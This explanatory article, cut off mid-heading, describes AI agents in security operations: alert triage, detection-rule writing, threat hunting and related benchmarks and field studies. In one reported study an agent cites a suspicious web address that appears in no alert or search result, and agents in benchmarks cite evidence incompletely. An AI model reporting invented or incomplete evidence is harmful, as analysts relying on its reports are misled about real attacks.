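# AI agents in threat hunting and security testing: benefits, dangers and the codifying of expert judgement

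## What do threat hunters and security testers do, and what is an agent that does their work?

A threat hunter searches an organisation's computer records for intruders that automatic warnings have missed. A penetration tester attacks the organisation's systems, with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses before a criminal does. Both jobs have relied on experienced people using search tools and scanners. Security teams now give parts of both jobs to AI agents, which are language models that choose an action, run it through a software tool, read the result and then choose the next action.

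Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers published between January 2023 and March 2026 on such agents. They trace the interest in these agents to the nature of the work. An analyst inspects evidence, forms a hypothesis, runs a tool, interprets the output and revises the plan, and rarely settles a case with one answer.

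### The security operations centre and its records

Much of the defensive work is done by a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. There are thousands of SOCs, and according to *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from the American non-profit MITRE, no two are organised in exactly the same way.

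A SOC's raw material is telemetry, the records (or logs) that computers and networks produce about what happens on them. A Windows computer, for instance, writes a record with the event number 4624 whenever someone logs on successfully. The sample record in Microsoft's *4624(S): An account was successfully logged on* has 27 data fields below its header. Here are two invented records, cut down to the fields that matter most:

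```
2026-03-10 08:52  event=4624  computer=FIN-PC-014  account=r.hale  logon_type=2   source=127.0.0.1
2026-03-11 02:14  event=4624  computer=FIN-SRV-02  account=r.hale  logon_type=10  source=10.20.7.31
```

In the first record, r.hale logged on at the keyboard of an office computer (type 2) at 8:52. In the second, the same account opened a remote-desktop session (type 10) on a finance server at 2:15 the next morning, from another machine inside the company. Neither record contains any sign of an attack. Both logons succeeded, so whoever made the second one had working credentials.

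Nobody can read such records one by one. Teams gather them in a platform for security information and event management (SIEM), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) describes. The platform collects logs from scattered machines, lets analysts search them in a query language, and checks them against stored rules and a baseline of normal activity. It holds only the logs it receives, so if an organisation forwards logs from ten of its twelve directory servers, no analyst or agent searching the platform can find events from the other two.

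### Triage, detection engineering and hunting

A detection rule is a stored query or pattern that raises an alert when telemetry matches it. Alert triage is deciding whether that alert is harmless or needs investigation. Detection engineers write the rules and keep adjusting them. A rule that is too strict misses real attacks, while one that is too loose produces so many false alarms that analysts begin to miss the real ones. The Australian Cyber Security Centre calls this second problem alert fatigue and considers it the more common.

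Two measures capture this trade-off. Recall is the share of real attacks that a method finds, and precision is the share of reported attacks that are real:

- recall = attacks found ÷ all attacks that took place
- precision = attacks found ÷ all alerts raised

Suppose a network sees 100,000 logons in a month, 10 of them by intruders. A rule raises 200 alerts, and 8 of those point to intruders. Its recall is 8 ÷ 10, or 80%, and its precision is 8 ÷ 200, or 4%. The rule flags only about one harmless logon in 520, but because attacks are so rare, analysts still open 24 false alarms for every real one. Recall is also hard to measure outside a staged test, because nobody knows the true number of attacks.

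In this example, threat hunters would look for the two logons that raised no alert. Maxam and Davis (2024), in *An Interview Study on Third-Party Cyber Threat Hunting Processes*, compare the SOC to guards at the gate of a military camp and hunters to patrols inside it. Hunters assume that an intruder has already got in, even when there is no sign of one. Maxam and Davis cite an IBM estimate that intruders stay on a network for 230 days on average.

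The usual textbook method starts from a hypothesis, a specific account of an intrusion that the available telemetry could confirm or refute. Hunters can also work without one, using statistics to look for odd behaviour and investigating what they find. Maxam and Davis interviewed 11 hunters at the US Department of Homeland Security and found that their teams also relied on this data-driven approach, although most of the literature recommends hypotheses. The sample is small, and six of the 11 had previously worked with one of the researchers, but few other first-hand accounts exist. For another, *Fuzzy to Clear* (2024), Milani, Starr and colleagues watched four experienced hunters over six sessions. They note that forming good hypotheses is often manual work that requires expertise.

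Many hypotheses start from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' goals (tactics) and the methods they use to reach them (techniques). Version 20, released on 13 October 2026, lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). One technique, T1078 or "valid accounts", is logging on with somebody's real credentials. MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2017) gives the example of the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity supply, in which the attackers used valid accounts to gain higher privileges, move between machines and keep their access.

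This technique is hard to catch with a rule because the attacker does what employees do every day. MITRE's *Detection of Valid Account Abuse Across Platforms* (2025) recommends checking event 4624, among other records, for unusual logon types, places and times. Each organisation has to work out for itself what is unusual.

### A small hunt, step by step

The following hunt is invented. The letter J marks each point where the hunter had to use judgement because the answer was not in any record or manual.

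The hunter works for an insurance company with 600 employees. The team has heard that a criminal group is luring insurers' staff to fake sign-in pages, so the hunter decides to look for stolen passwords before a dozen other topics on the team's list (J1). "Someone has stolen a password" is too broad to test, so the hunter narrows it to "someone is using a stolen password to open remote-desktop sessions on the finance servers outside working hours". An intruder could just as easily be elsewhere, but the hunter accepts that risk to get a question that can be answered in a few days (J2). Bianco's *Hypothesis-Driven Hunting with the PEAK Framework* recommends this kind of narrowing and suggests that hunters write down the actor, the behaviour, the location in the network and the evidence they expect to see.

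The query, in simplified form, is:

```
event = 4624 AND logon_type = 10 AND computer = FIN-SRV-*
AND (time before 07:00 OR time after 20:00) AND date in last 30 days
COUNT BY account, source
```

It returns 61 logons from three accounts. A systems administrator made 48 of them, all from the administrators' own machine. A contractor who looks after the payroll software made 12, on the last two nights of February. The remaining one is r.hale's logon at 02:14.

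A single odd logon attracts attention, but an intruder with the administrator's password would be hidden among the 48. The hunter checks those against the maintenance calendar, finds that they match, and decides that no more checking is needed (J3). The hunter then compares the odd logon with what is normal for Hale. Over the past 90 days, every other logon by that account was on a weekday, between eight in the morning and seven in the evening, at Hale's own computer. The address 10.20.7.31 belongs to a shared machine in the post room.

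There could still be an innocent explanation. Finance staff at this company work late at the end of a quarter, and some borrow the post-room machine when their own breaks down. The hunter knows this from having worked there, and concludes that neither habit explains a session in the middle of the night on 11 March (J4). The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations with sensitive data to keep some of this work in-house for a similar reason. Outside providers can spot activity that would be abnormal on any network, but may miss subtler signs without deep knowledge of the organisation's own.

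The hunter decides to ask Hale by telephone, because an intruder with the password may be reading Hale's email (J5). Hale was asleep at 02:14 and remembers typing the password into a page about a pension form the week before. The hunter concludes that someone has stolen the credentials and calls in the incident response team at once, although watching the intruder for another day might reveal more (J6).

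The hunt ends with a new detection rule that raises an alert when an account opens its first remote-desktop session in 90 days on a finance server. Next time, ordinary triage should catch this pattern.

### Permission to attack

Penetration testers approach the same network from the attacker's side. *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Radack, 2008) summarises the testing guide of the US standards institute NIST, which groups penetration testing with techniques for confirming suspected weaknesses. A scanner lists possible holes, and the tester finds out whether an attacker could get through one. An external test starts outside the network, often with a search of public information. An internal tester usually starts with an ordinary user's access and tries to gain more. Some tests are covert, approved by senior management without the IT staff's knowledge. Testing can give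 a more accurate picture than reviewing documents, but it can also disrupt the systems under test.

For that reason, the testers and the owner agree on limits beforehand. The scope sets out which systems and actions the owner has authorised, and the rules of engagement set out how the testers will work. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions* warns that testers who neglect this stage may face legal trouble. A test and a break-in can involve the same technical steps and differ only in whether the owner gave permission. Nothing on the network marks where that permission ends, and a computer one address outside the agreed range responds to a scanner just as one inside it does.

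Testers can be arrested and charged even when they have real permission. On 11 September 2019 police arrested two men who were testing the security of a county courthouse in Iowa. They faced burglary charges and bail of $100,000, and prosecutors dropped the case the following January, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020). The two testers, De Mercurio and Wynn (2026), write in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* that the state's judicial branch had hired them and authorised physical tests at five locations. Their lawsuit against the county and a co-defendant ended in January 2026 with a payment of $600,000, according to Diaz (2026) in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*.

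### From fixed automation to agents

Security teams automated parts of their work long before language models. Many SOCs run software that carries out playbooks, which are written procedures for responding to specific events. A playbook for the new rule in the invented hunt might look up the source address, disable the account and open a ticket. It would take the same steps in the same order every time, which makes it fast, cheap to run and easy to test in advance. But it would also lock out a new payroll contractor on the first night of work, because whoever wrote it did not foresee that case. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that badly configured automation can mistake regular behaviour for an incident and interrupt services.

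With an agent, nobody fixes the order of steps in advance. Given the hypothesis from the invented hunt, it would work roughly as follows:

1. **Instruction.** The model receives a text that contains the task, any rules it must follow and a list of the tools it may use, such as a log search and a staff directory.
2. **Tool call.** The model produces a request in a set format, for example a query for night-time remote-desktop logons on the finance servers. The model itself only generates text, so separate software has to run the query.
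3. **Result.** That software adds the 61 logons to the text and passes the whole of it back to the model.
4. **Next choice.** On the basis of everything so far, the model requests something else, perhaps Hale's logons over 90 days, or writes its conclusion and stops.

Steps 2 to 4 may repeat many times. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides the loop more finely into eight stages, including planning and a final stage in which the agent evaluates its own output. According to the survey, simple agents skip several of these stages.

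The software around the model is the scaffold. It supplies the tools, controls when the loop ends, and provides memory. A long investigation can produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the scaffold may store earlier findings elsewhere and bring them back when they are relevant. Some scaffolds divide the job among several agents, most commonly one that plans and others that carry out the steps. A scaffold can also load an expert's written instructions for a particular kind of task, a package that several vendors call a skill.

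The scaffold also determines how much an agent may do without asking. Shahriar and colleagues distinguish four levels of autonomy, in which an agent may only make recommendations, assist a human operator, act alone but wait for approval at critical points, or work from start to finish with little or no human involvement. The same model can run at any of these levels. In the research they surveyed, agents for attack had more autonomy than agents for defence, which often needed a person's approval. Use of the word "agent" also varies. Nie and colleagues found that some papers apply it to a single model with one tool and others to teams of models with planners and critics.

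Ayenson's *Agentic Frameworks*, a paper from the security company Elastic, gives an example of how an agent's flexibility can help. A rule flags every encoded command in PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, as malicious. An agent investigating one of these alerts could notice that the script matches an approved administration tool and mark the alert as a probable false alarm. A playbook could do the same only if its author had thought of that tool. The example is a vendor's illustration of a design, so it doesn't show how often agents get such cases right. Flexibility also makes an agent's behaviour harder to test beforehand, because the agent may take different steps on two runs of the same case.

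An agent is also limited to what its tools return. It could have run every query in the invented hunt. But it would have known about the borrowed post-room machine only if someone had written that down, and it could have questioned Hale only if the scaffold allowed it. Ayenson mentions a similar gap, in which suspicious activity may come from an authorised security test. If an agent cannot establish whether a test is under way, it can conclude only that someone needs to investigate further.

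## What routine detection work do agents take over, and what is gained?

Much of a SOC's routine work is moving information between unconnected systems. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral researchers joined a large university's SOC as entry-level analysts. They found that analysts spent much of a shift copying details by hand from one tool to another and waiting for results, and only a small fraction of the time deciding whether an alert was a real intrusion. The researchers therefore built an agent that gathers the evidence and drafts a report but leaves the decision to the analyst.

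### How an agent triages an alert

In a paper from February 2026, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, follow an early version of this agent through a real alert. A computer at the university had contacted an outside address over an encrypted connection, and the traffic matched a signature for a server that controls a backdoor called SteamCleanup. The agent worked in six steps:

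1. It searched one log platform for connections between the two addresses and found them.
2. It looked up the destination on VirusTotal, a service that collects the verdicts of many security scanners. Of 95 scanners, 17 flagged the domain name and none flagged the numerical address.
3. It searched a second log platform for the internal address behind the one in the alert.
4. It checked which device had held that internal address at the time.
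5. It looked up the device's owner in the university's directory.
6. It wrote a report with the evidence attached, concluded that the computer was probably compromised, and recommended isolating it and blocking the domain.

A well-written playbook could run the same look-ups, but it could not easily weigh the results, which in this case included 78 scanners that had not flagged the domain.

The agent can also get this part wrong. Another alert warned of a possible SQL injection (an attack that hides database commands in a web request) disguised with a function called REVERSE. The agent relied on the signature and some VirusTotal detections as strong evidence instead of examining the request itself. It called the traffic malicious and recommended isolating the server. The analyst then told it to examine the request, which was for an image with "Reverse(1)" in its filename, and the agent changed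 its verdict to a likely false alarm.

### Why most flagged alerts are still false

Real attacks are so rare that most of the alerts a triager flags will be harmless, even if it seldom flags a harmless one. The same was true of the logon rule in the first section. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 alerts are real, and that an agent flags 95% of the real alerts (its recall) and 1% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). It will flag 95 real alerts and 9,999 harmless ones.

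- real alerts flagged = 0.95 × 100 = 95
- harmless alerts flagged = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999
- all alerts flagged = 95 + 9,999 = 10,094
- precision = 95 ÷ 10,094 = 0.94%

The agent judged 99% of the alerts correctly, but fewer than one in 100 of those it flagged was real. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a program that dismissed every alert would be right 99.99% of the time.

Such an agent could still be very useful. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, reports that large companies receive more than 3,000 alerts a day. At that rate, a million alerts arrive in about 11 months, and the agent would pass on roughly 30 a day. One person can read them all if each takes 15 minutes. The agent would dismiss five real attacks among the million alerts. But Fuchs also reports that many organisations leave nearly half of their alerts uninvestigated, and a team that skipped half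 at random would miss about 50 attacks.

The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested models on 100 alerts, half of them real. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, caught all 50 real attacks and cleared 46 of the 50 false alarms, for an accuracy of 96%. Its false-alarm rate was therefore 4 in 50, or 8%. Applied to the million alerts above, that rate would produce 79,992 false alarms, or about 240 a day, and only one flagged alert in 800 would be real.

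OpenAI's GPT-5 cleared all 30 false alarms in a smaller set, though it missed one of the five real attacks. Clearing 30 false alarms is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because a model that wrongly flags 9% of harmless alerts would still clear 30 in a row about one time in 17. For half of the flagged alerts to be real, the agent in the worked example could wrongly flag only about one harmless alert in 10,500, and confirming a rate that low would require testing on many thousands of alerts. Newer models may well do better, but small, balanced test sets cannot establish by how much.

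Missed attacks are also a problem. In *REFINE* (2026), engineers at the Chinese company Baidu adjusted an agent's instructions for a working industrial SOC. They required it to catch every high-risk alert in the tuning set and, within that limit, to close as many false alarms as possible without a person. Of the methods they compared, only theirs reached full recall on the tuning sets for all four kinds of alert. Putting missed attacks first is sensible, but the agent may still miss high-risk alerts that were not in those sets.

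### From a threat report to a draft rule

Agents also write the rules that produce the alerts. Security companies regularly publish reports on how particular attackers work, and detection engineers turn them into queries. The Norwegian security company mnemonic tried to hand over part of this work to language models in 2023. The models invented ATT&CK techniques, could not process long reports, and gave inconsistent answers, so the company did not adopt them. mnemonic's *Agentic detection engineering* describes the workflow the company has since built.

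One report described an attacker who used an existing administrator's account to log on to a FortiGate, a network security device, that was reachable from the internet. The attacker then turned on a tool that records passing traffic, in order to capture LDAP messages, which computers use to query a company's directory of accounts. An agent reads the report and picks out behaviour that a rule could detect. For each one it lists the ATT&CK techniques, the logs that would contain traces and the false alarms to expect. It next searches the company's existing rules, to avoid writing one that the company already has. Finally, it drafts the new rule. In simplified form, with invented field names, the draft for this case would look like this:

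```
source = FortiGate AND type = system
AND message CONTAINS "sniffer"
AND (message CONTAINS "port 389" OR message CONTAINS "port 636")
```

LDAP usually uses ports 389 and 636. An administrator repairing a faulty directory connection might run the same command, so an analyst has to decide whether the rule makes sense on a given network. At mnemonic, an analyst reviews every draft before it goes into use, because a draft can reflect a misreading of the report, or look plausible and still flood the team with false alarms. The company calls the new process faster and more consistent, but publishes no figures on the time saved or how many drafts pass review.

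*CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft researchers, measured how well agents do this job. The researchers re-enacted attacks from 37 public threat reports and rule references on machines in an isolated part of Microsoft's Azure cloud and recorded the telemetry. They then gave agents 50 tasks, including writing a rule to detect attackers who use the Linux command `at` to run a malicious program later. An agent can look up reports, inspect the log tables and try out queries before it submits its rule.

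The score runs from 0 to 1. Finding the right report counts for 12.5% of it, naming the right ATT&CK techniques for 7.5%, choosing the right logs for 10% and running at least two successful queries for 5%. The remaining 65% is for the quality of the rule. Another language model grades part of that, and the rest is the F1 score of the query's results, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

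F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. A rule with 80% recall and 4% precision, like the one for intruders' logons in the first section, would have an F1 of 0.08.

In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.637, the highest of 16 model configurations, and OpenAI's best, GPT-5, scored 0.572. Microsoft's post *CTI-REALM*, updated after a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives a new top score of 0.685. In July the Japanese company Sakana AI reported 72.1% for a system that directs a group of other models. Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu-Cyber* calls this a "success rate", which is misleading because an agent earns part of the score for intermediate steps even if its rule is useless. Claude Opus 4.6 earned about 76% of the points for those steps and 57% for the rule itself.

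The average scores across all models in the March test were 0.585 for attacks on Linux computers, 0.517 for attacks on Azure's system for running packaged applications, and 0.282 for attacks on cloud accounts and services. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the last figure to the difficulty of connecting evidence from several kinds of log. But they had only eight cloud tasks and classed all of them as hard, while many of the Linux tasks were easy, so the test cannot separate the effect of the platform from that of task difficulty.

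The researchers also took away the agents' access to the threat reports, and the scores of five models fell by between 0.077 and 0.150. They conclude that the reports are essential for good rules, but their figures support a weaker claim. An agent without the reports automatically loses the points for finding the right one, and given the benchmark's weights, those lost points account for most of the drop. The quality of the rules, scored separately from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.01 to 0.07.

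In CTI-REALM, the agents tested their rules on only one to three days of telemetry from a small environment. A rule that raises no false alarms there could raise hundreds a week in a company with 50,000 computers.

### A controlled study of analysts

Scores for agents alone do not measure whether they help the people who use them. In July and August 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, randomly assigned 148 people with experience in SOCs or incident response to two groups. Both groups investigated two alerts, one group with ordinary tools and the other with an agent made by Dropzone AI. The first alert concerned unauthorised access to files in Amazon's cloud. The second concerned a series of failed logins, which suggested that someone was trying out stolen passwords. *Beyond the Hype* (2025), the association's report on the trial, found that the group with the agent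 finished 45% faster on one alert and 61% faster on the other.

Random assignment makes it unlikely that the group with the agent simply had faster analysts. The results on accuracy are harder to interpret. The Alliance highlights accuracy gains of 22% on the first alert and 29% on the second for analysts with the agent. But Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives accuracy from the same report as 97% with the agent and 86% without it on the first alert, and 85% and 81% on the second, which are relative gains of only about 13% and 5%. The two sets of figures may measure different things, since Dropzone AI's *Beyond the Hype*, the vendor's page about the study, ties the larger ones to "identifying required actions".

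Dropzone also had an interest in the outcome. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release (2025) describes the company as a corporate member that supports the project but has no influence on the content. Dropzone advertises the study as using "Real alerts", although the Alliance used simulated ones. More importantly, both alerts were serious, and someone had already escalated them for closer investigation. The study therefore provides evidence that an agent speeds up the investigation of a suspicious case, but no evidence on whether it can safely dismiss the harmless alerts that make up the majority.

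### An agent in a university SOC

The agent at the university worked on whatever alerts came in. Banstola and colleagues spent about 14 months in the SOC and offered the agent to experienced analysts for the last four months. It ran on models inside the SOC, so no sensitive data left the network. It could read tickets and logs but could not change anything, and analysts could rewrite its instructions. The researchers compared its drafts with six analysts' final reports on 108 tickets. Three of the six handled 100 of the tickets.

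In the four weeks before the researchers added screenshots, analysts ran only three tickets through the agent. They didn't want to rely on text that a model might have made up, and one insisted on repeating every look-up by hand. The researchers then had separate software capture an image of each page the agent consulted, so analysts could check the evidence at a glance. In the last four weeks, analysts used the agent on 48% of the SOC's tickets. Other things changed in the same months, including the agent's instructions and the analysts' shifts, so the screenshots may not explain all of the increase.

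Analysts used the agent's text, in whole or in part, in 98 of the 108 reports (91%). They were less willing to accept its judgement:

- They filed the same verdict as the agent on 72 tickets (67%).
- They deleted the action it recommended on 34 tickets (31%), usually while keeping most of its evidence and analysis.
- Of the 40 alerts that it called uncertain, they closed 26 as harmless.

In 15 of those 26 cases, the alert was about a Cloudflare tunnel, which makes a private computer reachable from the internet. This would be suspicious on many company networks, but the analysts knew that students at a university set up such tunnels all the time. The agent had no tool for finding this out.

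On seven tickets, the agent called the alert malicious but the analyst closed it as harmless. The researchers count one of these as a clear error because the agent reported malware on a computer when the malware was only mentioned in the alert's background notes. They regard the other six as matters of judgement. On another ticket, the agent cited a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The analyst found out that the address was made up only by asking where it had come from.

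When analysts changed the agent's verdict, they nearly always made it less alarming, and made it more alarming on only two tickets. Calling a real attack harmless would be a far more serious error. The agent judged 38 alerts harmless, and the analysts closed all of them as harmless too. Nobody outside the SOC re-investigated those tickets, so the study cannot show whether the agent and the analysts both missed a real attack. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the agent, and may have picked those it was likely to handle well.

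Banstola and colleagues estimate that the agent saved its three main users 30% to 50% of their time per ticket. They timed the work done with the agent but relied on the analysts' own estimates of how long it took by hand. One analyst closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes with the agent and had estimated about 15 without it. Another took a median of 20.6 minutes with the agent and had estimated 8 by hand for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one, so this comparison does not clearly show a saving.

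For the February paper, the researchers timed themselves working through eight tickets twice, once by hand and once with the agent, and reported a saving of about 40%. The times they list add up to 105 minutes by hand and 68 with the agent, a saving of 36%. The order made a large difference. When they did a ticket by hand first, the agent cut the time by 56%, but when the agent went first, the saving was only 4%, because they already knew the case when they did it by hand. Alternating the order roughly cancels this effect, but the sample is only eight tickets and the researchers were timing their own invention.

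### How many teams use agents, and why others hesitate

Surveys from 2026 put the share of security teams that use AI anywhere from 25% to 79%, largely because their questions differ. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 79% of 444 people working in security operations use some kind of AI or machine-learning tool, but only 36% have made such tools part of a defined workflow. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that 77% of organisations have generative AI among their security tools, though the vendor adds that some respondents may be confusing different types of AI. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), a survey of 250 people for another vendor, Prophet Security, found that 40% run AI in their security operations centre.

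*Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports the lowest figure, from an October survey by the threat intelligence company Flashpoint. The survey also asked the narrowest question, which was about agents in particular. A quarter of security teams were actively using agents for defence, and 20% were running a closed trial. Another 35% were considering them for the next 12 to 24 months, and 20% had no plans. Teams with agents used them to retrieve information and rank alerts, and in some cases to block addresses.

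Some security professionals in the survey worried that agents would make wrong decisions. "An agent that's confidently wrong is worse than one that's slow," one respondent told Flashpoint. Others mentioned leaks of sensitive data, the difficulty of auditing an agent's actions, regulation, cost, and how much control an agent should have. Crowley is also concerned that analysts may accept results they lack the skill to check.

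Teams that already use AI disagree about what they have gained. In Kohgadai's survey, 72% of them said it had cut their alert investigation time by at least a quarter, but 46% of the teams that had built their own tools had since scrapped or replaced them. The Hacker News (2026) reports an early 2026 survey of about 200 SOCs that asked about overall value instead of speed. About 10% of respondents rated the value of AI as excellent, 19% as good, and the other 71% as some or none. All these figures are respondents' own impressions, and an analyst can save minutes on every ticket without the SOC catching any more attacks.

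How a team introduces the tools may explain some of the difference. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes six months in the SOC of a multinational company, where two researchers built language-model tools with the analysts who would use them. The analysts were sceptical at first, but kept using the tools after several rounds of changes based on their feedback.

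## How does an agent hunt for intruders that no alert has reported, and how well?

A hunt begins with a guess or a weak clue, whereas triage begins with an alert about a particular event. The evidence may be a few dozen records among hundreds of thousands. An agent works much as the hunter did in the invented case of the post-room computer. It forms a hypothesis from a threat report, a clue or the model's general knowledge of attackers' methods, and runs a query to test it. When a record looks relevant, the agent takes a value from it, such as an account name, a network address or the number that identifies a running program, and searches for that value in other logs, which analysts call pivoting. Each pivot can link one account, program or machine to the next, until the agent has a chain of events to report.

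### Following an intruder from record to record

*APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this work with reconstructions of 56 attacks. The attacks were drawn from published reports on advanced persistent threats (APTs), skilled groups that break into a network and stay there. Software generated the logs that each attack would have left, mixed with ordinary activity. Only about six in 10,000 of the 16.4 million records belong to an attack.

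The agent can search the logs but cannot change anything. It receives three alerts, one from the attack and two from ordinary activity, without knowing which is which. The alerts make the task easier than a hunt with no lead, but the one from the attack covers only a small part of it, and the agent has to find the rest.

One reconstruction is of a 2019 intrusion by a group known as APT27. Its logs hold about 166,000 records, of which roughly 84 belong to the attack. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running in the company's Codex scaffold, investigated it as follows:

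1. It looked up the alerts and followed one about a web request. The address that had sent the request led to a later request for a page called error2.aspx.
2. It searched the server's own records for that file and found that w3wp.exe, a program that runs websites on Microsoft's server software, had created it.
3. It used process identifiers, the numbers that a computer gives to running programs, to trace later activity by s.exe, thinprobe.exe and, on a separate branch, plugin_host.exe.
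4. It found an outgoing connection from thinprobe.exe and matched it to an encrypted session in the network monitor's logs.
5. It set aside a nearby check of a security certificate as ordinary traffic.
6. It wrote a report that cited the records behind each claim. It listed as hypotheses what it could not establish, including how the attackers had exploited the server and what the encrypted session contained.

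The agent used 22 operations, which returned 152 records. Those records held enough evidence for all 13 attacker actions on the researchers' list, but the agent cited enough for only 10 in its report.

About 70% of the actions that the full logs can support need at least two records to establish them. In step 2, for example, the record of the file's creation identifies the program responsible only by a number, and a second record links that number to w3wp.exe. Wang and colleagues give credit for an action only if the report cites a complete set of records that establishes it, but they accept any such set when there are several.

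For the creation of error2.aspx, the agent put one of the required records in a different part of the report, where it did not count. For plugin_host.exe, it cited the program's start but not its end, which the scoring rule also required. Gaps like these would hardly mislead a reader, but strict marking doesn't explain most of the omissions. Across the whole test, GPT-6 Astra found 76 actions that it failed to support in its reports, and for 80% of them it cited none of the relevant records.

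### Where the evidence gets lost

An attacker's action can be missing from a report because the logs never recorded it, because the agent did not find the evidence, or because the agent found the evidence and left it out. Wang and colleagues separate these causes with four counts:

- N = all the attacker's actions on the researchers' list
- R = those that the available logs could establish, which they call recoverable
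- O = those for which the agent's searches returned enough evidence
- K = those for which the report cites enough evidence

The share of the whole attack that the report establishes is then the product of three rates:

K/N = (R/N) × (O/R) × (K/O)

Three of the investigations lost evidence at different points. Two of them concern an attack with malware called Spyder.

| Investigation | N | R | O | K | K/N |
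|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT27, all logs, GPT-6 Astra | 13 | 13 | 13 | 10 | 77% |
| Spyder, network logs only, GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 60% |
| Spyder, all logs, MiniMax-M3 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 10% |

For the last of these, the formula gives 9/10 × 6/9 × 1/6 = 1/10. The searches went about as well as in the other Spyder investigation, but the report failed to support five actions for which one query had returned complete evidence. Checking the report against the agent's own search results might have helped a great deal, whereas more logs would hardly have helped. In the network-only case, most of the loss came from missing logs, which no improvement in the agent could have replaced.

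For their main comparison, Wang and colleagues ran eleven models on ten of the 56 attacks, removing various parts of the logs to make 47 cases per model. The logs could establish 81.8% of the attackers' actions. On average, the agents' searches returned enough evidence for 44.3% of these recoverable actions, but their reports cited enough for only 25.0%, which is about a fifth of everything the attackers did.

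These averages include four older models from the Chinese company MiniMax, each of which cited enough evidence for less than 10% of recoverable actions. GPT-6 Astra had the best result on both measures, finding enough evidence for 75.5% and citing enough for 48.2%. It took a median of about eight minutes per case. In its 47 reports, it cited no harmless background records as part of an attack, whereas GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, cited 163.

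The agents also did much more than look up the alerts. With full logs, the prescribed look-ups alone returned enough evidence for 16.4% of the recoverable actions, while GPT-6 Astra's whole investigation returned enough for 80.3%. But in the 43 cases with at least three recoverable actions, its reports cited enough evidence for at least half of those actions in only 19 cases, and never for all of them.

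All eleven models missed a late step in an attack attributed to a group called MuddyWater, when a program associated with the DarkBit malware started. A single record would have been enough to establish this, but no model retrieved that record from any of the five versions of the logs that contained it, although at least one model found the attack's first malicious script every time. A response team relying on the models' reports would not have known to look for DarkBit.

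The scores measure whether a report cites the right records, so an agent can earn credit for a report that misinterprets them. One agent reported that malware was making contact every ten minutes, but the two connections it cited were 75 minutes apart. Wang and colleagues give no scores for human hunters, so it is unclear whether 48% is better or worse than a person would manage.

Every case in the test also contains an attack, whereas a real hunt may well search a network with no intruder on it. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) includes 10 harmless scenarios alongside 16 attacks, all drawn from a large public set of system logs. Harmless scenarios are needed to measure false alarms, which can overwhelm a hunt just as they do triage.

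### Different logs, different findings

Organisations keep different logs. Some have no monitoring software on certain machines, and others delete records after a few days or keep only a sample. Wang and colleagues imitated these differences by giving agents up to seven versions of the logs for the same attack. With the full logs, 97.3% of the attackers' actions could be established, compared with 85.3% from the computers' own records and 37.3% from network records alone.

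The researchers then tested whether agents still find an action when some logs are removed but the rest can support it. They compared investigations using full logs with separate ones using only the computers' own records, and counted only the 41 actions that each set of logs could establish. Across eleven models, this gave 451 chances to support an action. The reports cited enough evidence in 27.5% of them with full logs and in 25.9% with the reduced logs, a fall of only 1.6 percentage points.

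The two sets of reports did not support the same actions, however:

- supported with full logs = 124
- still supported with reduced logs = 80
- lost = 44, or 35.5% of 124
- newly supported = 37

The new findings almost cancelled out the losses, so the overall score barely moved. In 32 of the 44 losses, the agent's searches had not returned enough evidence. In the other 12, the agent found the evidence but did not cite it properly. The researchers saw a search go wrong in another test, which used a different scaffold. With the full APT27 logs, an agent quickly retrieved the two records linking w3wp.exe to error2.aspx. With the reduced logs, it queried a web log that had been removed and never found the two records, although they were still in the logs.

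Much of the 35.5% loss in findings may be ordinary variation between runs rather than an effect of the change in logs. The researchers did not measure how much an agent's findings vary when nothing changes, but one of their controls suggests that the variation could be large. When they removed only harmless records, 21 of 81 supported actions, or 26%, lost their support. That comparison used a somewhat different set of attacks, so subtracting 26% from 35.5% would not isolate the effect of the logs.

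Response teams face a similar practical problem in either case, because one investigation may miss things that another would have found. The stronger models were more consistent. When the logs changed, GPT-6 Astra lost support for 1 of 20 actions, while MiniMax-M3 lost it for 10 of 19.

### Starting without a lead

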